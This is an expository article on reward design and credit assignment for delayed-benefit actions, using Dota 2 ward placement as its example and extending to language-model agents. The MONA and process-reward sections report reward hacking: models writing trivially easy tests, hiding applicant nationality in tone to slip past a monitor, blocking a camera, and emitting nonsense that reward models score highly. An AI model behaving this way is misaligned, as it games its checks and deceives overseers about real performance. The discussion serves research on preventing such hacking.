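Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe one such bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They give a network random weights and never train it. A second network receives the same images and learns to predict the first network's output. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar images and improve with training, so they use the prediction error as a measure of novelty and as the bonus. With this bonus, their agent beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without copying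 human play.

The bonus could help an agent discover wards, which show it parts of the map it has rarely seen. It fades as those parts become familiar, so it is less likely than a fixed bonus to keep supports placing useless wards indefinitely. But it may fade before the cores have learned to use the information the wards provide.

Novelty can also draw an agent to the wrong things. In the standard example, an agent rewarded whenever it fails to predict the next picture could watch random static on a television for ever. Random network distillation avoids part of this problem because it predicts the output of a fixed rule, but endless new kinds of picture can still keep the error high. In Dota 2, a fight between ten heroes looks different every time, while an empty jungle path always looks much the same. The novelty bonus would therefore favour a ward that shows the fight, even though seeing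 the empty path may be how the core knows he can stay.

Burda and colleagues also found that once their agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it kept playing around dangerous objects. Those situations were still unfamiliar because it had seldom survived them. A support with this bonus might spend too much time close to enemy heroes. Their agent also had trouble saving keys for doors it would reach much later, and a team has to ration its wards in a similar way.

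A reward for information gain is based on how much the agent's uncertainty falls, so its effect depends on what the agent is uncertain about. If the reward counts only what the agent learns about how the game works, the agent gets nothing for watching random static. But once it knows the game, it also gets nothing for placing a ward, which shows only where enemies are in this match. If the reward counts knowledge of the current match, the agent keeps getting rewarded for wards, including the useless one at the enemy's fountain. Like novelty rewards, neither version measures whether the information would improve a decision. DREAM's reward comes closer to measuring this.

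### Small tests and full matches

None of the experiments described here with RUDDER, TVT, hindsight credit or COMA used a full five-on-five match. OpenAI and Tencent reached professional level with PPO and shaped rewards, so they may have had little reason to try a more complicated method.

Tencent used one related idea at full scale by giving its value function information hidden by the fog during training. Mesnard and colleagues describe a similar use of the opponent's observations in StarCraft II as a hand-designed version of their own approach, because those observations explain part of the result that the player couldn't have known about.

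Pignatelli and colleagues write in their survey that the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood. *SpikeCredit* (2026) calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge and argues that agents first need a way to preserve the information on which later credit depends. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* gives credit only to steps it marks as important, which would suit wards if it marked the right steps. The paper discusses COCOA and several other methods but doesn't test its own method against them, so there is little basis for ranking the methods.

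Researchers could compare these methods on ward placement without training a whole team from scratch. They could take a trained team whose cores already respond to what wards reveal, freeze nine of the ten heroes in the game, and retrain one support with each method, rewarding it only for wins. Because the cores already use wards, a well-placed ward could help the team from the start of training. Freezing the opponents would also keep the value of each ward spot from shifting. Differences in where the support learned to place wards would then mostly reflect how well each method assigned credit.

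## Using human play and judgement in place of a written reward

People know a lot about wards that nobody has turned into a formula. Recorded matches show where experienced players put them, and an expert can often tell a good ward from a bad one quickly. Designers can train an agent to copy recorded play, or reward it when a judge approves of its actions. Either approach can get an agent to place wards long before it has learned that they help win matches.

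### How AlphaStar learned from replays

StarCraft II, a strategy game usually played one-on-one, also has fog of war. Players build an economy and an army, and scout by sending a unit to see what the opponent is building. Like a ward, a scout helps only if the player reacts to what it reveals.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game. DeepMind first trained a network on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, to predict each action from everything the player had seen and done so far. It then refined the network on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players before it had ever received a reward.

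Reinforcement learning came next, with an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues kept using human data in three ways. The agent started from the imitating network. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from that network's. In some matches it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay. They summarised the strategy as the order of the first 20 units and buildings the player made, plus a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the match. This reward depended on how closely the agent matched both.

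Their reason for using human data resembles the problem with wards. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

They tested the human data in a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three factions:

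| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the extra reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. The agent without human data was therefore far worse than the very easy opponent. It might have improved with longer training, but the other agents had the same training limit.

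The penalty added 380 points, far more than the 84 that reinforcement learning added without it. One explanation is that agents without the penalty gave up useful human habits before learning what those habits were good for. OpenAI saw something similar when its agents quickly learned never to use a new action.

Imitation also helps with scouting and warding because replays contain both the support's habit of placing wards and the core's habit of reacting to them. A team that copies the replays can learn both habits at once and avoid getting stuck with neither. The penalty then discourages the support from abandoning wards during a run of bad luck.

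The extra reward probably helps less with scouting. If a human player built an observer, an invisible flying scout, the agent is rewarded for building one too. But the list doesn't record where the observer went or whether the player changed his plans because of it, so an observer that never leaves the base would still count as a match.

Vinyals and colleagues report no experiment on scouting, so the benefit for scouting is an inference. They did test a value function that sees the opponent's observations during training, an idea Tencent also used. Agents trained with it won an average of 82% of matches against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% without it.

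### What a replay leaves out

An agent that imitates human players can learn where they place wards without learning why. A replay of a Dota 2 match doesn't include the conversation in which a team agreed to attack. Suppose players ward the river when they plan to attack and their own jungle when they plan to defend, and nothing on the map reveals the plan. A network trained on their replays will ward both places in the same proportions as the players did, but its choice won't depend on what its own team is about to do.

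The network may also learn the wrong cue. Good players often replace a ward shortly before it runs out, so the network could learn to place wards where one is already standing. If an enemy destroys the first ward early, the cue disappears, and the agent may leave the area unwatched just as someone is preparing an attack there.

Imitation also copies mistakes. If most players choose the obvious cliff, so will the agent, and opponents will know where to look.

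Reinforcement learning can correct some of this. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar's reinforcement learning started only with agents that had learned by imitation. After 44 days of training against a growing collection of other agents, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. But the penalty that protects useful rare habits also protects bad ones. An agent would stop placing the cliff ward only if the reward for winning gave a clear enough signal against it, and a single ward's effect on winning is hard to detect.

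### Comparing short clips

A judge can respond to what the agent actually does, including things no human player would do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. A network, the reward model, learned to give each step a reward r̂ that explained the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

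P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise r̂, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a clip of a support planting a ward to a clip of him hitting a creature. The formula then gives the ward clip ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. If the judges don't distinguish between good and bad ward spots, the result is a fixed bonus for placing wards, with all the faults of a hand-written one.

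The method needs surprisingly few comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each simulated robotics task and nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, because people could recognise a good backflip even though nobody had a formula for one. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

Each Atari agent was trained on 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score, because people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert were confusing and hard to judge.

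Their clips lasted one or two seconds. In the running example, the attack comes three minutes after the support plants the ward. The judge therefore sees the planting or the escape, but not both. To prefer the clip with the ward, the judge has to predict what the ward will do.

Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but they would take longer to judge. People took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison. Watching two three-minute clips one after the other takes six minutes, so 5,500 comparisons would take 550 hours instead of about five. Faster playback would reduce the viewing time, but the judge would still have to work out whether the ward had caused the escape.

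Two-second clips taken at random would also contain few wards. With 22 wards in a 45-minute match, about 1.6% of clips would show the team planting one. Among 5,500 pairs, only one or two would show a ward in both clips, the comparison that would teach an agent to tell a good spot from a bad one. Designers would have to choose the pairs deliberately. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs for which several copies of the reward model gave differing predictions, but this made results worse in some tasks.

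Judges also have to keep evaluating the agent's play as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, agents playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Similarly, a reward model trained only on sensible wards might not learn to penalize a pile of wards at the support player's feet.

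### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Christiano and colleagues assume in their formula that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. This would work badly for wards, since a clip of a player placing one contains almost no reward. When a program replaced the human judges and compared clips by game score, it scored two clips without points as a tie, so it would also score a clip of a perfectly placed ward and a clip of a hero standing still as a tie.

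Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the agent's choices fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the best average return the agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the average return if it first takes action a and then plays perfectly. An optimal clip has a regret of zero. In their model, the probability of preferring a clip depends on the difference in regret, just as it depended on the difference in reward in the earlier model.

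Suppose a support can either hit a creature for a reward of 0.4 now or plant a ward that will bring the team a reward of 1 later. The choice comes only once and there are no other rewards, so the best return is 1.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Value left at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the creature | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Plants the ward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

About 60% of people will prefer the clip with the creature if they judge by reward, but about 65% will prefer the ward if they judge by regret. Judgements by regret already include people's predictions of the ward's later benefit, so the agent doesn't have to wait three minutes to see it.

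To test which model better fits people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid to its destination. Every step costs money, and hitting a sheep ends the trip with a large loss. The researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The reward model had an average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the reward model typically gave people's choices a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fits better, but much of what people chose remains unexplained.

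A second result is more directly relevant to wards. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, so they were taking some account of what would happen after the clip ended. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim about language models, and argues that people judge an unfinished piece of work by imagining how it is likely to continue.

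This is much easier in the grid than in Dota 2, because everybody can see the destination and the sheep, and the volunteers had practised the game first. Knox and colleagues state that their model assumes people can recognise optimal play, and that this assumption holds less well for people with less expertise. A volunteer who had never played Dota 2 would see a hero walk into the trees, put something on the ground and walk back while his teammates fought, and might not recognise this as good play.

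People may also switch between judging decisions and judging results. A support who places a sensible ward but still loses a core has made a good decision with a bad outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the design of the questions can push people either way, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), from the same group, examines this possibility. For wards, designers would probably want to ask which hero made the better choice given what he knew, rather than which clip looks better.

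### When approval becomes a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if judges do assess decisions, a reward model trained on their answers learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, A\* = Q\* − V\*, instead of a reward. The best action in any state then scores 0 and every worse action scores less. In the example, planting the ward scores 0 and hitting the creature scores −0.6.

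If these scores are exact, adding them up as if they were ordinary rewards does no harm. Knox and colleagues show that exact scores equal the original reward after potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, V\*. Nobody knew how to write down that potential for wards, but good judges would supply an estimate of it.

Estimated scores contain errors, however, and some errors add up. If the best action in some state scores slightly above 0, an agent can collect the surplus repeatedly by returning to that state. For example, if the model gives 0.1 instead of 0 for planting a ward, a support who plants one, waits for it to expire and plants another gets 0.1 each time, like the bicycle that earned a reward on every lap. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the highest-scoring action at each step instead of adding up scores over time. The 0.1 error then matters only if it changes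 which action ranks first.

### Minecraft tasks without a score

Most of Christiano and colleagues' experiments used games with a score, which let them check the results. The MineRL BASALT competitions used tasks that nobody had written a reward for, set in Minecraft, a game about exploring and building. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) contrasts BASALT with a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, whose tasks have known reward functions.

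The organisers described four tasks in words: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building a pen for animals in a village, and building a house that suits its village. A program can check whether there is water on a hillside, but can't easily judge whether the waterfall is attractive. Contestants could use any kind of human feedback that people who knew Minecraft could give after at most half an hour of extra instruction. *BEDD* (2023) presents human demonstrations and evaluations for these tasks, and argues that human feedback isn't critical for identifying the task in most other benchmarks.

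People also judged the results. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in 2022 the organisers converted human comparisons of pairs of agents into TrueSkill ratings, treating each comparison as a match. This gives every agent a score without anyone having to define what makes a good waterfall.

No method was clearly best in the first competition. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different approaches, reached similar performance and did well on different tasks. Fewer teams took part than in MineRL Diamond. The rules allowed approaches that used no human feedback, so the results can't show how much the feedback contributed.

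BASALT shows that people can rank agents on tasks that have no reward formula. But judges can see a finished waterfall, while a ward may succeed by preventing an attack, which they can't see. Organizers of a ward competition could pause recorded matches, show judges the map with the fog lifted, and ask which of two ward placements they would rather have for the next five minutes. The judges would still be predicting, but they would have the relevant facts and enough time to think.

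### Approval before the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on prediction deliberately. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. Training ignores all later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

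When the support plants a ward, the overseer would look at the map and give, say, 0.5 for a spot on the enemy's likely route and 0 for one at the support's feet. The three-minute delay would no longer matter for the support's training, because the whole reward arrives with the action. But to get the ward into the jungle, the overseer would also have to approve of the steps that take the support there, or treat the whole trip as one action.

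Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, which made the second reward simple to get. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training would have room to improve it.

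In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal it through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found none. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

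The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed a box in front of the camera and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

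They also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and they rewarded the first step according to the copy's decision. The hacking came back, because the summary could still influence the copy. Playing on from copies of a match is the most convincing way to measure a ward's effect, but using those results as approval would give up much of MONA's protection.

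The drawback of the method is that an agent gets no credit for a good move the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. An agent would have the same problem learning to place a good ward where no expert would put one.

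The MONA paper considers the method most useful when nobody can fully trust the measure of success, and doesn't recommend it for current systems. Nobody disputes who won a match of Dota 2, so designers have little reason to accept MONA's drawbacks there. They might still use the early approval to get warding started, then train on wins. MONA also can't stop a trick that takes a single step. If the overseer always approves of wards on cliffs, the support will learn to place them there whether or not they help the team.

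### Language models as judges and reward designers

A language model that has read about a game can answer far more questions than human judges, who are slow. *Motif* (2023) used a language model, Llama 2 70B, to compare pairs of the short messages that describe many events in NetHack, a dungeon game. It then trained a reward function on the model's preferences, and an agent could learn from that reward.

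In one example, the model preferred a message about a staircase to one saying that the hero had run into solid stone, because a staircase may lead to progress. Finding a staircase, like placing a ward, matters mainly for what comes later, so the preference reflects some foresight. In another example, the model had no preference between an empty message and the one about stone, since neither contained much information.

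Game messages would be a poor basis for judging wards, because a message announcing a new ward would read the same for every spot on the map, and a ward that shows an empty jungle might produce no message. The judge would need to know where the ward, the heroes and the towers are, and understand what those positions mean.

A language model's knowledge of the game may also be poor. FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter when asked about it. Current models have far more knowledge than either of these, but they could still recommend ward spots or rely on ward lifetimes from a version of Dota 2 that Valve has since changed.

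A language model can also write the reward function. *Eureka* (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots, trained agents on it, and gave the model a summary of the results to help it improve the code. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac set and on 15 of 20 tasks requiring dexterous hands. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks. Many of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the method did more than reproduce what experts would have written.

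Eureka's advantage comes from testing many rewards. For a robot hand, researchers can train an agent with each reward and measure whether it does the task. To compare rewards for placing wards in the same way, designers would have to retrain at least the support agent with each one and then play tens of thousands of matches. Without such a test, they would have reasonable-looking code that might reward the wrong thing, as hand-written bonuses do.

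### What the judge doesn't understand

One objection to every form of judgement is that judges can't give proper credit to a move whose value they don't understand. Suppose opponents always check a certain cliff, so a ward there is nearly worthless, but 70% of judges still prefer it to a less obvious spot. The reward model will score the cliff about 0.85 higher than the other spot. Asking another thousand judges will make this figure more precise by averaging out individual mistakes, but it won't correct the mistake most judges share, so the support will still place wards where opponents destroy them.

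One reply is that judging an action is easier than performing it. The people who taught the robot to do backflips couldn't have controlled its joints themselves. Likewise, a spectator who sees the map without fog may recognise that a ward covers the only route to the core, even if he could never have survived long enough to place it. But human judgement works best when the quality of an action is visible. If a spot is good because opponents don't expect a ward there, even an expert may think it worse than the cliff.

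Designers can also give judges more help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets or teams of researchers as more powerful sources of approval, though the overseer then has to worry about whether those predictors share his aims. For wards, designers could test the judges by having agents continue copies of a match with and without a ward, then checking whether the judges had predicted its effect. If each test took about 78,000 matches, OpenAI's rate of play in 2018 would allow roughly 27 tests a day. That is far too few to reward every ward, but enough to find out over a few weeks which judges predict well. The tests would measure a ward's value to those agents, though, and people might use it differently.

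AlphaStar's agents first copied human play, and training on wins then took them far beyond it. This suggests that human judgement can teach a support to place reasonable wards and a core to respond to them, and that the team can then learn from the results of its games, which no judge has to predict. But one ward affects the result so little that an agent that already wards well enough to win may take a very long time to discover a better spot.

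## The same problem in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. The model writes text, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer or finishes a task. Some of these turns resemble placing a ward. Searching the web, asking the user a question, writing a test for a program or noting down an intermediate result usually produces no part of the final answer. The benefit comes several turns later, if the agent uses what it has learned.

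Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight for next week. The agent can guess the day and the airport, or it can ask. Asking takes a turn and some of the user's patience, and it helps only if the reply changes the booking. An agent that books the cheapest Monday flight regardless of the reply gains nothing by asking, just as the core who always stayed gained nothing from a ward.

### Where the comparison with wards breaks down

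Researchers can copy a conversation at any point and continue it as often as they like. If a clarifying question raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, then by the formula used earlier for wards, detecting the difference takes about 98 continuations with the question and 98 without. Wards required tens of thousands of matches, but a single step can matter much more in a short task. Copying works less well when the agent deals with a live website or a real person, because researchers can't restore the earlier situation, such as a user who hasn't yet heard the question.

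A language model also starts with human knowledge. It has read many examples of people looking things up and asking what somebody meant, so it will try a sensible search before it is ever rewarded for one. Exploration is therefore much less of a problem than it was for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which started from random play. The agent that searches usually uses the result itself, and it usually has no opponent who learns to hide the useful pages.

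A program can check the answers to many tasks, such as maths problems or code with tests. Other tasks, such as writing a report, are harder to reward than Dota 2 because they have no agreed result to trace back to the early steps.

### One reward for the whole run

Developers often give the agent an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A common way to learn from it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt, or run, gets a reward r. The advantage of run i is

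Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training then applies this one number to everything the model wrote in that run.

Suppose an agent has to find out when the designer of a certain bridge was born, and makes four attempts.

| Run | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the bridge's length, then finds the designer's biography and answers correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
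| B | Answers from memory, wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Looks up the bridge's length and guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Finds a biography of the wrong person and answers wrongly | 0 | −0.58 |

In run A, finding the biography gets an advantage of 1.73, and so does looking up the length, which didn't help. GRPO has only one result per run and no value function that could show when the agent's prospects improved. As in Dota 2, training can distinguish the useful action from the useless one only over many runs.

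The credit can also go to the wrong run. If the agent finds the biography but misreads the date in run A, and happens to remember the right year in run B, the useful search gets an advantage of −0.58 and answering from memory gets +1.73. If every run fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the search.

Unlike OpenAI Five's training method, GRPO doesn't need a value function to carry credit back to early actions, because it applies the final reward to the first step at full strength. But that reward also includes noise from everything else in the run.

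Groups in which all runs get the same reward are common. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted them early in the training of a seven-billion-parameter model that made five attempts at each task. They made up 31% of groups on a set of programming tasks and 76% on τ²-Bench, which consists of long customer-service tasks. If each attempt succeeded 5% of the time, all five would fail about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), which is close to the τ²-Bench figure. Larger groups help, but at that success rate even 16 attempts would all fail 44% of the time.

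Kong and colleagues also saw agents lose the habit of gathering information. In two of their three sets of tasks, agents trained with an existing method took fewer turns and wrote less from the start, and often made decisions before they knew enough. The human knowledge that makes exploration easier at the beginning doesn't stop agents from losing a habit that training fails to reward.

### Rewards for single steps

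A process reward scores the individual steps instead. The early case for it came from mathematics, around 2022 and 2023. A long solution may go wrong in its third line, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show where the error is. A solution may also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which an outcome reward then reinforces. Researchers therefore had people mark individual steps as right or wrong and trained a network, called a process reward model, to predict these marks. Kong and colleagues write that such feedback brought clear gains on math problems because it kept errors from building up.

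Researchers can also label a step without human help by continuing from it many times and counting the correct answers. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) object in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* that this needs many samples. If a step leads to the right answer half the time, eight continuations give an estimate with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a slightly helpful step from a useless one.

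DeepSeek tried and abandoned process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave in its report. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also thought that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that the reward model needs further training to stay up to date. For R1-Zero, the version before R1, DeepSeek used only fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

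The first two objections are even stronger for searches and questions than for mathematics. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, but the value of a search depends on what the agent already knew and what it does next.

DeepSeek ran into the problem raised in the third objection with another kind of learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when the company used a reward model for helpfulness, the language model learned to write answers that scored well but did not match what people prefer, and it could get worse at complex reasoning.

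Later experiments found the same pattern with process rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent trained on a process reward model kept raising its process reward while its task success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the limited data the reward model was trained on, 10,000 runs, and to the agent's drift away from the kind of behaviour in that data.

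*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between a reward model trained on human step labels and one trained without them, using each to train a language model. The language model eventually hacked both, but much later with the unsupervised one. In the crudest form of hacking, it gave empty or nonsensical answers that the reward model scored highly. The researchers then trained a third reward model in the ordinary supervised way, on the same solutions, but replaced the human labels with the unsupervised model's own. The crude hacking disappeared, which suggests that the human labels, rather than the training method, had caused it. This is surprising because human labels might seem safer. The test used only one language model, so the result may not generalize.

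### Comparing choices made in the same place

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get a score for single steps without a reward model. Runs that start from the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of an online shop. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the agent took in that situation and compares what followed. An action's total advantage is

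A = A(run) + ω · A(step)

A(run) is the usual GRPO advantage, and A(step) is how far the discounted return after this action exceeds the average for all actions taken from the same situation. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1.

In the paper's example, an agent looks at a page of search results in an online shop. In one run it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another run it clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the right item, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one, and 0 for going to the next page. Subtracting their average, 0.60, gives step advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. GRPO would give both visits to the results page in the successful run the same credit.

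Whether visiting the wrong item deserves less credit depends on what the agent learned there. If the visit revealed a detail that led to the right choice, it had some value of information, but two runs aren't enough to measure it. Many runs could be, because those that skipped the visit would do worse. GiGPO's comparison would then include the value of information, since GiGPO compares actions by their results, regardless of what caused those results.

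Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO in a simulated household and in the online shop WebShop, with groups of eight runs. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate in the household from 77.6% with GRPO to about 90%, and in the shop from 66.1% to between 72.8% and 75.2%, depending on how they scaled the advantages. These are averages over three training runs. The comparison added about half a second to each six-minute update.

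GiGPO needs situations to recur. In the household environment, more than 65% of situations did, partly because untrained agents repeat themselves in loops. When no situation recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. A research agent that writes its own search queries will rarely see exactly the same page of results twice.

The matching also ignores what the agent has already observed. Two agents may stand in the same kitchen when only one of them has looked in the fridge. GiGPO groups their next actions together, although the agent that looked may do better because of what it saw. This difficulty led Araya-López and colleagues to define rewards on beliefs instead of states.

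### Rewarding progress towards a known answer

Wang and colleagues reward the change in knowledge directly. Their method, IGPO, uses questions with known answers. After every turn, it computes the probability that the model would now give the right answer a, and rewards the turn with the increase:

rₜ = π(a | question and turns 1 to t) − π(a | question and turns 1 to t − 1)

π here is an average probability per token, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. The final turn gets an ordinary outcome reward for how well the answer's words match the correct ones.

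In the bridge example, suppose the model initially gives the right year a probability of 0.10. Looking up the bridge's length leaves that probability unchanged and earns 0. Finding the designer's biography raises it to 0.70 and earns 0.60, even if the agent later misreads the date. Finding the wrong person's biography might lower it to 0.05 and earn −0.05. Even if all four runs failed, the agent would still learn which search was useful.

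IGPO rewards changes in a forecast, as RUDDER does, but it adds these rewards to the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Over a run, the added rewards sum to the final probability of the right answer minus the initial one, and this total is never subtracted later. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply. This probably does little harm here, because an agent that is more confident of the right answer will usually give it.

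On seven sets of questions that required web searches, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 51.9 for GRPO under the same settings. The gain was larger for a three-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.6 with IGPO and 32.3 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the smaller model's frequent failures, which leave GRPO with more groups in which all rewards are equal. If they are right, the advantage may shrink further for the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

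They also trained models on the information reward alone. The larger model scored 52.8, slightly more than with the outcome reward alone. It did better on the four sets whose questions typically require combining several facts and worse on the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information reward isn't subject to reward hacking, but the result shows only that the agents in this experiment, which could just search and answer, found no way to raise the model's probability of the right answer without learning something relevant.

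If the agent picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, as it does in training, IGPO's average reward for a search nearly equals the search's value of information. For example, a search that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.70 increases the agent's chance of being right by about 0.60. Unlike a reward for lower uncertainty, IGPO's reward also gives no credit for irrelevant facts. But if the agent always gives its most likely answer, a search that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.90 doesn't change its answer, and IGPO still rewards the search with 0.30.

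*CIGPO* (2026) uses a related reward for agents that read evidence. In its experiments, runs with correct answers collected an average information reward of 4.06, compared with 2.10 for properly formatted runs with wrong answers. *CIGPO* cautions that this difference may only mean that some questions were easier.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the same measure to choose where to start new runs. Because text can be replayed, the method starts them from points partway through a run where the agent has just learned something useful, so more of the training data comes from promising situations. It improved accuracy on seven sets of questions with a similar amount of computation, and the trained agents generally made fewer searches. Like IGPO, it needs a reference answer, so neither method can reward the searches behind a report that has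 no single correct version.

### Questions to a user

When an agent asks a user a question, there may be no answer key, so Kong and colleagues measure whether the reply affects what the agent does next. Their method, InfoPO, computes the probability of the agent's next action twice, once with the real reply in the conversation and once with "No information found" in its place. The reward for asking is the average difference in log probability per token. If the next action is a booking and the real reply raises the probability of each of its tokens from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

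Like Howard's formula, InfoPO gives no credit for a reply that would never change the agent's action. But it also gives credit when the reply changes the action for the worse. An agent that misunderstands the user and books a flight to the wrong city would earn as much for its question as one that books the right flight. InfoPO also measures only the effect on the next action, so a reply that matters three turns later may earn nothing.

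Kong and colleagues therefore combine the information reward with the outcome reward, giving the information reward more weight when all runs in a group have the same outcome. On a mixture of user-facing tasks, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.267 without training to 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best competing method. Rewarding changes of mind is evidently not enough to teach a model to decide well, since training with the information reward alone raised the score to only 0.312. A second, smaller model trained that way scored 0.319, slightly below its score of 0.326 before training.

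They also checked whether the agents had learned to ask vague questions that would draw out long replies. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were questions about a specific detail the task required and 12% were general open questions. When they kept the weight of the information reward fixed, general questions became much more common.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, come closer to measuring what a question is worth. They reward a reply by what happens afterwards in simulated conversations:

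reward(reply) = average of R over simulated continuations

R combines task success, a penalty for long conversations, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A language model with a hidden goal plays the user. This is the same experiment as the one with copied matches earlier, except that a conversation is much shorter than a match.

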